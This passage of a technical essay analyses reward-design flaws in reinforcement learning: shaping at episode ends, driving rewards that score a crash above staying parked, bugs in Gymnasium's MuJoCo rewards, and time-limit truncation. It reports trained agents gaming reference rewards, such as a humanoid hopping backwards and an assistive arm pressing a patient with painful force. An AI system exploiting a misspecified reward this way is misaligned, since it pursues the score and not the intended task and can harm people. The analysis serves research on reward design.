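When an episode ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes, and its size depends on the agent's choices. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

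The fix is to set the potential to 0 in the state where the episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum, which only moves the problem back one step.

The leftover term comes from the same automatic 0 after an episode ends that causes the bias in imitation learning. In the theory with γ below 1, an ended episode continues forever in an absorbing state, where shaping gives (γ − 1)Φ at every step. The discounted sum of these terms exactly cancels the leftover, but programs stop when the episode ends and leave them out.

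The correct version can look like a bug. In the ledge example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting. An agent that falls on its first step goes from a potential of −20 to the 0 assigned to endings, so it receives a shaping bonus of 20. An agent that walks to the goal receives the same 20 in small amounts along the way. Because the totals are equal, the bonus doesn't favor falling over walking to the goal, but someone who reads the code or watches the rewards could easily mistake it for an error and delete it.

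Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, even when they are bad. Suppose a faulty step penalty gives an agent a return of −10 for reaching the goal and −6 for falling off a ledge. Shaping that adds 20 to both returns makes them 10 and 14, so the agent still falls. If the designer breaks the rule that terminal states must have a potential of 0 and leaves the ledge at its ordinary potential of −20, falling yields −6 while reaching the goal still yields 10, so the agent walks to the goal. This mistake hides the faulty step penalty, and the agent will start to fall when a colleague later corrects the shaping.

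The discount factor in F must also match the one in the learning algorithm. If the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with an algorithm that discounts at 0.99, a move forward adds 1 to the return and the move back subtracts only 0.99 after discounting, so circling gives the agent a small net gain rather than zero.

Potential-based reward shaping can remain valid when there are several objectives. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) extends the method to rewards with a separate component for each objective. The designer is still responsible for weighting the objectives.

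### Why separate designers repeat the errors

One reason is that introductions give formulas without all their conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues present the potential-based shaping formula and advise designing Φ carefully so that the best policy does not change, but they leave out the rule about endings at that point. Any bounded potential preserves the best policy if that rule is followed, but otherwise even a sensible potential may change it. Roy gives the same formula and explains that the total shaping reward does not depend on the policy, which is true for endless tasks but not for episodes that can end at different potentials. A student could follow either introduction exactly and still change the objective.

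The other reason is that a formula usually works where its author first tried it. The step penalty in the ledge example is correct up to 15 steps, and the corridor bonus gets the agent to the goal at γ = 0.99. In imitation learning, a reward that never goes below zero works well on tasks where a robot must not fall. A successful test in such a setting makes the designer more confident in the formula but is little evidence that it will work on the next task. Roy also notes that most research uses established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, so many researchers never have to move a formula to a new setting and find out where it fails.

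These errors produce coincident failures even when the designers choose different numbers. Two designers who use a step penalty tend to fail on the same tasks, those with a distant goal and an easy way for the agent to fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is high for these tasks and low for the rest. A designer who uses a survival bonus will instead fail on tasks that the agent is supposed to finish.

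Language models now reproduce some of these formulas. The prompt in *RDA*, for example, combines components between 0 and 1 with one large reward on success. If a component measures closeness to the goal and success ends the episode, this recipe contains a survival bonus. With γ = 0.99, an agent that hovers just short of the goal and scores 0.9 per step has a return of 90, which is more than it would get by finishing for a success reward of 50. How large the success reward must be depends on the discount factor, which the recipe does not specify.

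How often designers copy these formulas rather than devise them independently is much less certain. Many practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had started from someone else's reward, but the survey does not show which formulas they took or whether they copied any errors. Resemblance is also weak evidence of copying, because penalizing an agent for time is an obvious idea and two people could easily arrive at −1 per step independently. Stronger evidence would be a more distinctive trace, like the stray "ant" in Farama's Hopper documentation.

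## The same flaws in nineteen published driving studies

Research on self-driving cars is a good place to look for shared reward bugs, because separate teams publish their rewards and cite the work they built on. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers from this field and found the same few flaws in most of the rewards they could test.

### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The 19 papers include all 13 on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began, and six from respected venues that focus on driving. Knox and colleagues arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 to study closely. Only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step in full, so they got the missing details from the other nine papers' authors. The patterns were so consistent that the researchers did not repeat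 this process for the rest of the 19.

They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five shows that the reward is flawed, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward favour a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 arguably |
| 2. Preference order | Does the trip that everyone would prefer have the higher return? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
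| 3. Risk tolerance | At what crash rate do driving and staying parked score the same? | For all 9, a higher rate than the estimate for drunk drivers aged 16–17 |
| 4. Loopholes | Does undesirable learned behaviour raise the return? | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | All 10 left out at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count |
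| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the agent performed well? | Yes, for all 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 did |

The fifth check is the most open to dispute. It assumes that a complete driving reward covers progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Few researchers would aim for all of these in a prototype, and Knox and colleagues call the exercise highly subjective.

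The shaped rewards encouraged habits such as overtaking, steering straight or staying in the lane. These usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy. Only Jaritz and colleagues, who trained cars for a racing game, described a harmful effect. Their reward kept the cars in the middle of the track, so the cars missed the best line. The table lists this as the subtle loophole.

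### A crash halfway or a parked car

The second check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking place. Presumably everyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. The calculation is short for the reward that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used to train an example agent. Their paper introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the reward at each step is:

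r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h and Δc is new collision damage. The last two terms are changes in the proportion of the car that overlaps the sidewalk (Δs) and the opposite lane (Δo).

Knox and colleagues assume a route of 1 km, a speed of 60 km/h, total damage of 1, and a car that is fully in the wrong lane when it crashes. The return of the failed drive is then:

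500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

A car that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than one that stays parked, which gets 0. Crashing is still not the best policy, because a completed trip yields 1,003, but ranking it above staying parked is a serious error if the car has not yet learned to drive well.

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, but including it would only make a crash late in the drive count for less. The assumption that damage is at most 1 is more doubtful, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the measurement as accumulated impact and mention a large penalty for hitting pedestrians. Still, the recorded impact would have to exceed 25 million before the crash scored below the parked car.

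The table lists the returns for all nine rewards and identifies each reward by its paper's first author. Returns are comparable only within a row, because the rewards use different scales and route lengths.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Jaritz (2018, racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
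| Chen (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Wang (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

For Cai's reward, Knox and colleagues give a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The table uses the corrected value of −2,342, which agrees with the rest of their calculation.

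In all seven rewards that fail, the car collects reward on every step while it drives well but is penalized for a crash only once, if at all. The imbalance is easier to see with the penalties converted into distance. Liang's reward includes the speed in km/h ten times per second, which adds up to 36 for every metre driven. The penalty for hitting another car is 100, so the car makes up for it in less than three metres. (Overlapping the opposite lane adds a further penalty.) Chen's penalty of 10 equals the reward for about one metre of driving, Min's about seven and Toromanoff's less than one. These penalties hardly matter over a trip of several hundred metres, though they might look severe next to the reward for a single step.

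Isele's and Cai's rewards pass because they give nothing for driving itself. Both penalize time and collisions, and Isele's adds 1 on arrival. The car therefore cannot accumulate a positive total before it crashes.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Passing the second check means only that a certain crash scores below staying parked. The third check asks how likely a crash can be before staying parked scores higher. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking have the same expected return when:

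G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This value of p is the *indifference point*. Isele's task is to cross a junction, with a reward of −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A four-second crossing takes 20 steps and has a return of 0.8. A crash halfway has a return of −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds has a return of −1. Solving for p gives:

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

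Under this reward, crossing is better than waiting unless more than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this threshold into distance to compare it with human drivers. At the threshold, the car completes p / (1 − p), or about 5.06, successful crossings and half of a failed one for each crash. With a crossing of about 20 metres, that is 0.11 km per collision.

Cai's reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. That is still about 2,000 times the crash rate per kilometre that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because they score even a certain crash above staying parked.

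The human figures are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues started from police-reported collisions, which exclude many minor ones, and multiplied the teenagers' risk by 37 to account for alcohol. In addition, Isele's and Cai's cars drove only through junctions, bends and crowds, where each kilometre is more dangerous than on an average road. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap, but probably by less than a factor of 2,000.

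The indifference point also depends on settings that a designer may not think of as part of the reward, such as the time limit. For junctions with a blocked view, Isele's team allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. If everything else stays the same, the total penalty for waiting rises from 1 to 3, and crossing scores higher than waiting even if a third of attempts end in a crash.

### Which terms the papers copied

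Five of the nine papers used CARLA: Dosovitskiy's, Liang's, Chen's, Wang's and Toromanoff's. This makes the simulator an obvious candidate for a common cause, and in one case the papers document the borrowing.

Dosovitskiy's and Liang's rewards both penalise overlap with the opposite lane. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites the earlier paper, compares the two papers' agents, and describes its reward as a change to the earlier paper's "five reward terms". Liang and colleagues dropped the reward for distance towards the goal, because the route markers were too far apart to give useful feedback, and added penalties for unexpected steering angles. The remaining terms still cover speed, collisions, the sidewalk and the opposite lane. *CIRL* also repeats, word for word, the earlier paper's sentence on when an episode ends.

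CARLA made this penalty easy to adopt because it reports the fraction of the car that overlaps the opposite lane, and a designer only has to multiply that number by a weight. The simulator's developers also distributed a standard test. In April 2018, *CARLA 0.8.2* (felipecode, 2018) announced a release with a set of driving tasks and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Liang's team used the same four kinds of task and the same time limit, which is the time a car would need to reach the goal at 10 km/h. Wang's paper uses this limit too. Sharing a time limit makes results comparable, so it is weaker evidence of a copied reward than the cited terms.

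Liang and colleagues say they set the scale of their rewards by following Coach, a reinforcement learning library that already supported CARLA. Their reward therefore drew on at least two shared sources, a paper for the terms and a library for the scale.

The terms also changed. Dosovitskiy's formula penalises the *change* in overlap, so a car loses at most 2 for entering the opposite lane and regains it on returning. Without discounting, a car could drive most of its route on the wrong side and incur no net penalty. Liang's version deducts 100 on every step of overlap, or 1,000 per second. The speed term changed in the same way, from a reward for accelerating to a reward for moving fast. One possible reason is that the main text of the CARLA paper mentions only "speed" and "overlap", not changes in them. Another is that Coach already used the later form. The new overlap penalty is much stricter,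 but the new speed reward lets a car make up for a collision penalty in three metres.

Knox and colleagues count the opposite-lane penalty as shaping. But they also list obeying the law among the outcomes a driving reward should measure, and driving on the wrong side is usually illegal. Even if they reclassified the penalty, Liang's reward would still include shaping because it also contains the steering penalties.

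### Similar terms without documented copying

Most of the other resemblances have no such record. Min's reward deducts 0.25 for a lane change, and Huegle's, another of the ten, deducts 0.01. The rest of the two formulas also differs, and anyone who wants a car to drive smoothly could think of penalising lane changes.

The penalty for leaving the middle of the lane is harder to classify. It appears in four of the 19 papers, including Jaritz's and Toromanoff's. Toromanoff co-authored Jaritz's earlier paper, which reported the harm the penalty did in the racing game, so the two rewards did not come from entirely separate designers. He probably brought the idea to the later paper, but shared authorship does not prove it.

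Knox and colleagues' own attempt at a reward term is good evidence that a task can lead separate people to the same flaw. They had just catalogued such errors in a survey, but they still made one when they first considered measuring progress by the obvious choice, the proportion of the route completed. They found the flaw only by comparing two policies. A car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, but passengers would much prefer the second car.

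Copying does not seem to explain the imbalance between driving and crashing either, since the imbalance also appears in Min's highway task, which ran in a different simulator, and in rewards with quite different terms and weights. Trial and error is a more likely common cause. If a high collision penalty leaves the car standing still, the designer sees the problem at once and lowers the penalty, but if the penalty is too low, the car drives and sometimes crashes, which looks like ordinary imperfect learning. Most of the papers with shaped rewards did not report the return, so their readers could not tell whether crashes came from the algorithm or from the reward. Eight teams tuning in this way could all end up with lenient penalties without reading one another's work. No experiment has tested this explanation, and all eight teams using trial and error does not show that it caused the flaw.

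### The case for lenient collision penalties

There is a practical argument for low crash penalties. An untrained car crashes often, so if the penalty for crashing is very high, the algorithm correctly learns that its current driving is worse than not moving. The car may then stay still and never gain the experience it needs to improve.

In Isele's task, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to reach roughly 2,000 km per collision, the estimate for the drunk teenagers. But for a beginner that crashes on half of its attempts, waiting is better than driving once the penalty exceeds 2.7. Designers also have a reason to value a steady reward for driving. When Liang and colleagues removed the speed term, success on one test fell from 71% to 20%.

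Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping whose effects are known. Liang's team did the first, training the network to imitate 14 hours of human driving before reinforcement learning began. Knox and colleagues also point out that no single lenient penalty is right throughout training. As the car improves, the penalty has to grow to keep discouraging crashes, but the definition of the task should not depend on how well the car currently drives.

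They therefore suggest writing the true reward with the risk tolerance people would want on a real road. A temporary adjustment would lower the collision penalty early in training, then raise it to its true value. After that, the car would learn from the true reward alone.

The reply is convincing on what the reward should favor at the end of training, but less convincing on whether a car can learn from it. Knox and colleagues leave the experimental demonstration to future work. Isele's result is slightly encouraging, because the agent learned a satisfactory policy after the team tuned its reward, even though a beginner in that task would do better to wait. But it is weak evidence that an agent could learn with a penalty thousands of times larger.

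### Later rewards and reviews

Two CARLA papers from outside the survey use some of the same terms. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines speed, a squared steering penalty, −1 for leaving the lane and −0.1 per step. This is much like Chen's reward, which suggests a common origin, but the collision penalty is 200 instead of 10. At the paper's target speed of 8 metres per second, a car makes up for this penalty in about 20 metres if each step lasts 0.1 seconds, or about 80 metres if each lasts 0.4 seconds, as in Chen's setup. A car that crashes on a longer route can therefore still score higher than a parked car, even though the penalty is 20 times as large. *UMBRELLA* (2021) again penalises distance from the middle of the lane, but it also spreads the collision penalty over the nine steps before the crash so that the agent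 learns to recognise dangerous situations.

By 2024 the checks had not become routine. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports significant limitations in driving rewards and finds no comprehensive method for validating them apart from Knox and colleagues' eight checks. It describes these as impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes automatic tests built on software that generates critical traffic scenarios. This objection is fair for loopholes, which can occur in any of countless situations, but much weaker for the comparison between crashing and staying parked, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

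More recent reviews do not show whether rewards have improved. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) both cover work in CARLA, and the second compares the reward formulas of different studies. Such a comparison can show which terms recur, but whether crashing earns more reward than staying parked also depends on the weights, the length of a time step and the length of the route. No one appears to have repeated Knox and colleagues' calculation on a newer set of papers, which would require details that nine of the ten papers they examined left out.

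## Reward code inherited from benchmark environments

Most of the driving researchers wrote at least part of their own rewards, so it is hard to prove who borrowed from whom. Researchers who use a benchmark environment, a standard task for comparing learning algorithms, often don't write a reward, because the environment comes with a *reference reward* that its code calculates on every step. Anyone who installs the environment also takes on its designer's decisions and mistakes.

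### How a reference reward spreads

Researchers who try a new algorithm on a benchmark usually report its score under the reference reward, and that score becomes the baseline for the next paper. Changing the reward would make the scores incomparable, so later researchers keep it, including its bugs. Engineers with a new robot also want a reward that has already been used successfully to train a robot to walk, and the benchmark provides one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) points out that turning a design intent into an environment involves a number of decisions. Someone who imports the finished environment does not have to make those decisions.

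The walking robots in Gymnasium have spread in both ways. They run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and first appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's library Gym. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, Gymnasium is a separate project that started from Gym version 0.26. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper presenting the library, reports over 18 million installations, though many of these must be repeats or come from people who never use the robots.

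Some rewards spread within Gym itself. Gym's *Walker2D* describes the two-legged Walker as the one-legged Hopper with another set of legs. In Farama's current documentation, the Walker still has the Hopper's three default reward weights: 1 for forward speed, 1 for staying healthy and 0.001 for motor effort. *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* repeats these weights in MushroomRL, a separate library.

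MushroomRL has the numbers in its own code, so a correction in Gymnasium does not reach its users until someone makes the same change in MushroomRL. Other projects call Gymnasium's code instead. The running robot in Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, like the multi-agent Ant, takes its reward from Gymnasium unchanged. Its maintainers have since rebuilt it on version 5 of Gymnasium's robots, which includes Farama's corrections. Calling the original code therefore makes it easier to pick up both corrections and new mistakes.

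### One template for several legged robots

Farama encourages designers to reuse the reward code. In its announcement of version 5, Farama recommends the Ant environment for four-legged robots and the Humanoid environment for two-legged ones. It gives examples for the four-legged ANYmal B and Go1 and for a small humanoid, the OP3. Farama Foundation's *Ant* defines the reward on each step as:

r = b + w₁v − w₂‖a‖² − w₃‖F‖²

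Here b is the health bonus, v is forward speed in metres per second, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, and ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared contact forces. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* lists the same four terms with different weights.

| Robot | Health bonus | Weight on speed | Control penalty | Contact penalty | Healthy height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, version 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.2–1.0 |
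| MushroomRL's Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005, with contact forces off by default | 0.2–1.0 |
| ANYmal B | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Go1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.195–0.75 |
| Humanoid, version 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 1.0–2.0 |
| OP3 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.275–0.5 |

The examples for the three new robots change the control penalty and the healthy height but keep the original health bonus and speed weight. These two numbers largely determine how much risk of falling the robot should accept to move faster.

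If the small penalties are ignored, a Humanoid earns 5 per step for standing still and 6.25 for walking at 1 metre per second. In a 1,000-step episode, it has to walk for 800 steps without falling to earn as much as it would by standing still throughout. If the much smaller OP3 walks at 0.4 metres per second, it earns 5.5 per step and has to stay up for 910 steps. The same weights give the smaller robot less incentive to walk because it covers less ground in the same time.

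Farama offers these settings as a starting point, and engineers can change any of them. But its list of the most commonly changed settings leaves out the health bonus and the weight on speed. One possible reason is that an excessive control penalty keeps a robot from moving, which is easy to notice, while an excessive health bonus may only make it cautious.

A copy can also add settings that the original lacks. MushroomRL's Ant keeps all of Gymnasium's weights and adds a default discount factor of 0.99. Isaac Lab offers ready-made reward terms, so a designer can reuse a single flawed term, such as the penalty that counts twice when two termination conditions are met at once, without adopting a whole reward.

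### The bonus for unhealthy robots

Until version 5, the Ant and Humanoid environments had a bug that gave the health bonus to unhealthy robots, according to the Farama Foundation's pages for both. This is the bug the two invented engineers copied. Gymnasium 1.0.0, released on 8 October 2024, fixed it (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*).

By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so each fall earns the robot only one undeserved bonus, worth 1 for the Ant and 5 for the Humanoid. A Humanoid that stays up for a full episode collects 5,000 in bonuses, so an extra 5 hardly affects which policy is best.

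The fault matters more at the start of training. A Humanoid that falls on its twentieth step receives 100 in bonuses instead of 95. The old code also gives the same bonus for the step on which it falls as for any other, so the agent can learn that falling is bad only from the bonuses it misses afterwards. The corrected code withholds the bonus on the step when it falls. This may be why Farama reports faster learning after the correction, though its announcement does not give the size of the effect. The 5–7% faster training it reports is for a different change, the removal of observations that were always 0.

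CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, has a similar flaw. It gives a reward of 1 even on the step that ends the episode in failure. In Gymnasium 1.0.0, the maintainers added an option that removes this reward but left it off by default, so users who don't know about it still get the old reward.

### Contact forces that were always zero

The contact penalty is meant to discourage the robot from hitting the ground too hard. It depends on forces the simulator reports, which were always 0 in some versions.

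| Version | Released | Contact penalty for the Ant | Contact penalty for the Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2018 | 0 with newer simulator software | 0 with newer simulator software |
| 3 | 2018 | 0 with newer simulator software | 0 with newer simulator software |
| 4 | About 2022 | Left out unless the user switches it on | Always 0 |
| 5 | October 2024 | Always included | Restored |

For versions 2 and 3 of the environments, the fault depended on the version of mujoco-py, the package that connected Gym to the simulator. The Farama Foundation warns that contact forces may always be 0 with mujoco-py versions above 2.0, and recommends an older version to anyone reporting results with contact forces.

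With the current default settings, the missing penalty makes little difference to the Ant's objective. The Ant has 13 body parts with six force values each, and the code keeps every value between −1 and 1. The penalty therefore cannot exceed 0.0005 × 78, or about 0.04 per step, compared with a health bonus of 1.

The fault had a larger effect on what the agent could observe. In the original GitHub report, a user found that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the Ant's state were always 0. Another user pointed out that the missing information might make the task harder. An agent that has to infer when its feet touch the ground may learn more slowly, even if its reward is almost unchanged.

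The repair in version 4 introduced a new problem. The maintainers left contact forces out of the Ant environment by default because agents had seemed to do worse with them. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, records a contributor's objection that the two setups had used different reward functions. Only the setup with contact forces subtracted a contact penalty, so its return could be lower even if the robot moved just as well. In December 2022, a maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong and apologised.

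Another maintainer hoped that a note in the documentation would make a version 5 unnecessary. Version 5 came out almost two years later and always included the penalty. MushroomRL's Ant still has version 4's switch, and contact forces are off by default there too.

The documentation can also mislead someone who wants to rewrite the reward. On the Farama Foundation's page for the Humanoid, the formula limits the sum of squared forces to 10 and then multiplies it by 0.0000005, so the penalty can never exceed 0.000005 per step. But the description of the setting on the same page applies the limit to the penalty itself, which could then reach 10, twice the health bonus.

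### Keeping scores comparable

There is a good argument for keeping a flawed reward in a benchmark meant to compare learning algorithms. The comparison can still work when the reward encourages a poor way of walking, as long as every algorithm has the same reward. Correcting the reward would make older scores useless as baselines unless someone retrained all the older algorithms.

After users on GitHub found the zero contact forces, one asked whether anyone could still trust papers that had used the affected software. Another replied that comparing scores across simulator versions was pointless, but that comparisons within one version were as valid as before. The first user still worried that one algorithm might beat another under the new simulator and lose to it under the old one. Both may be right, because a fair comparison under one set of conditions need not predict the result under another.

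*Can we hop in general?* (2024) supports that worry with a case study of the Hopper. Several benchmark collections have their own version of this robot, and the choice of version can drastically change how well an algorithm appears to perform. The versions do not seem representative of one another. Keeping a reward unchanged therefore makes scores comparable within one version, but researchers may learn little from those scores about hopping robots in general.

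An engineer with a new robot has no older scores to match, and so has no reason to keep the flaw for comparability. The engineer needs the reward code to be correct so that the robot walks well, but researchers use the same code and need it to stay unchanged so that they can compare their results with earlier ones.

Maintainers compromise by publishing the corrected environment under a new version number and keeping the old one available. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* recommends version 5 as the one with the fewest bugs, while version 4 remains for reproducing earlier work. The maintainers moved versions 2 and 3 into a separate package with Gymnasium 1.2.0, released on 27 June 2025. According to the Farama Foundation, versions 2 and 3 perform identically with default settings, and their results are comparable with version 4's except for the Ant and the Humanoid. Version 5 differs from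 version 4 for most robots, although the Half Cheetah behaves identically in both.

A new version is easiest to justify when the old reward is useless. In AntMaze, the Ant robot has to find its way to a goal, and in one mode it receives a new goal whenever it reaches the current one. The old code moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was always 0, even when the robot had arrived. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics package record the fix, in version 4 of AntMaze, on 18 September 2023. Nobody could have learned much from comparing scores in that mode, so researchers lost little when it changed.

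An environment's version number may not reflect every change that affects results. Gym 0.21 changed the model of the Humanoid's body without changing the environment's version number, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after are not comparable. The zero contact forces came from the simulator software, which has its own version numbers. Code between the environment and the learner can also change. In April 2026, Gymnasium 1.3.0 corrected a tool that rescales rewards, because the variant for running several environments at once worked differently from the ordinary one. Readers cannot tell from the name "Humanoid-v5" alone which version of that tool processed the rewards.

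Old versions also remain in use for as long as people can install them. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* describes another library that offers versions 4 and 5 of the Ant but still accepts the name "Ant-v3", with the older set of 111 observations. This helps people repeat earlier experiments, but a designer who starts from an old paper's code may never come across the corrected version.

### High scores for strange walking

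Corrections like these fix code that does not do what its author intended, but a reference reward can also work as written and still favour the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports this problem in HumanoidBench, a newer set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

HumanoidBench's reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and low motor effort. Its reward for crawling is similar but asks for a low body and for staying inside a tunnel. The researchers trained policies on rewards that a language model had written, then scored the policies with the reference rewards too. Nine of 67 policies scored above 75%. Two of the researchers watched clips and rated how natural the behaviour looked on a five-point scale. All nine policies, some of which flailed wildly as they moved, received low ratings.

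The researchers wrote two policies by hand to rule out the possibility that the training algorithm had simply found a few odd ones. One hops facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both scored about as high as the nine learned policies.

The ratings alone are limited evidence. Both raters had co-written the study, so they knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. Across all the benchmarks in the study, they agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed the task (0.83). On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were at the minimum, so the raters could rarely disagree. Most of the low-scoring policies therefore looked unnatural too, and the ratings do not show that the reward favors strange movement over ordinary walking. The two hand-written policies are better evidence, because they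 show that a robot can score well without walking or crawling as a person would.

Whether backward hopping is a reward bug depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who only needs an upright robot to cover ground might accept it, but rocking in place is harder to defend. The consequences would be more serious in Assistax, a benchmark for robots that assist people. A robot arm meant to scratch an itch scored at least 75% on the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

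The study found closer agreement on Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers or pushing objects. Across ten of these tasks, human ratings of completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score, compared with 0.26 on HumanoidBench. It is easier to see whether a drawer is open than whether a robot is walking properly, and a reward for opening a drawer is probably easier to write too.

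### When designers never see the reference reward

The researchers hid the reference rewards from the language model, so it had to write its own from a description of the task and the environment's code. Most of the rewards it wrote were still weighted sums.

The reference reward still had an influence when its formula was hidden from the model, because most of the methods in the comparison used each trained policy's score to decide which rewards to keep. On HumanoidBench, those scores came from the reference reward. If the reference reward gives high scores to strange movement, these methods tend to keep rewards that produce it. The same could happen to a human designer who writes a reward from scratch but judges it by the benchmark's score.

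The generated rewards were also much closer to the hidden ones than chance would explain. The researchers used a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the average distance was between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four of Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

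In most cases the model's rewards were already close to the reference reward in the first round, so this similarity did not come from repeated revision. The researchers followed four methods on ten Meta-World tasks over five rounds. The distance to the reference reward fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

The tasks themselves may explain this similarity, since almost anyone who wanted a robot to move forwards would reward forward speed. The model may also have learned common reward formulas from its training data, or seen these particular rewards, which are public. The researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked in this last way. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards, so the different methods cannot count as separate designers. Repeating the experiment with several models on an unpublished environment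 would show whether the similarity depends on having seen the benchmark.

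## How environment interfaces change the objective being optimised

Even when a designer writes every line of a reward function, the reward usually reaches the learning algorithm through an interface that somebody else wrote. The interface also signals when an episode is over, and the algorithm learns from both the reward and this signal. If the signal is ambiguous, a correct reward function can still train an agent to pursue the wrong objective.

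### One call of the old step function

A program that trains an agent in Gym passes the agent's action to a function called "step". Before version 0.26, each call returned an observation of the new state, the reward, a true-or-false value called "done", and extra details called "info". When "done" was true, the program reset the environment and began another episode.

According to Gym's documentation, `done` could mean that the agent had solved the task, that time had run out, or that the physics simulation had reached an invalid state. The reason doesn't matter for resetting the environment, but it matters for learning. An episode ends in *termination* when the task itself is over, by success or failure, so no further reward can follow. It ends in *truncation* when something outside the task, such as a time limit, stops it while the agent could still have collected reward.

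Most learning algorithms use *bootstrapping*, which means that they learn partly from their own estimates. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards the target

r + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is its current estimate of the return from s′ onwards. After a termination nothing follows, so the target is just r. Many programs covered both cases in one line:

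target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

When done is true, (1 − done) is 0, which removes the estimate of future reward. This is right for a robot that has fallen over, but if the robot was walking well when time ran out, the algorithm wrongly counts all the reward it would have gone on to earn as 0. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* labels this line incorrect and replaces done with a signal that is true only for terminations.

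### A value of 100 that becomes 39.5

Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step, the task has no natural end and γ is 0.99. The true value of every state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100.

Now suppose the program stops each episode at a time limit and treats this as a real ending. The target for the last step is 1. For the step before, it is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and so on backwards. A state 50 steps before the limit gets a value of

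(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 39.5

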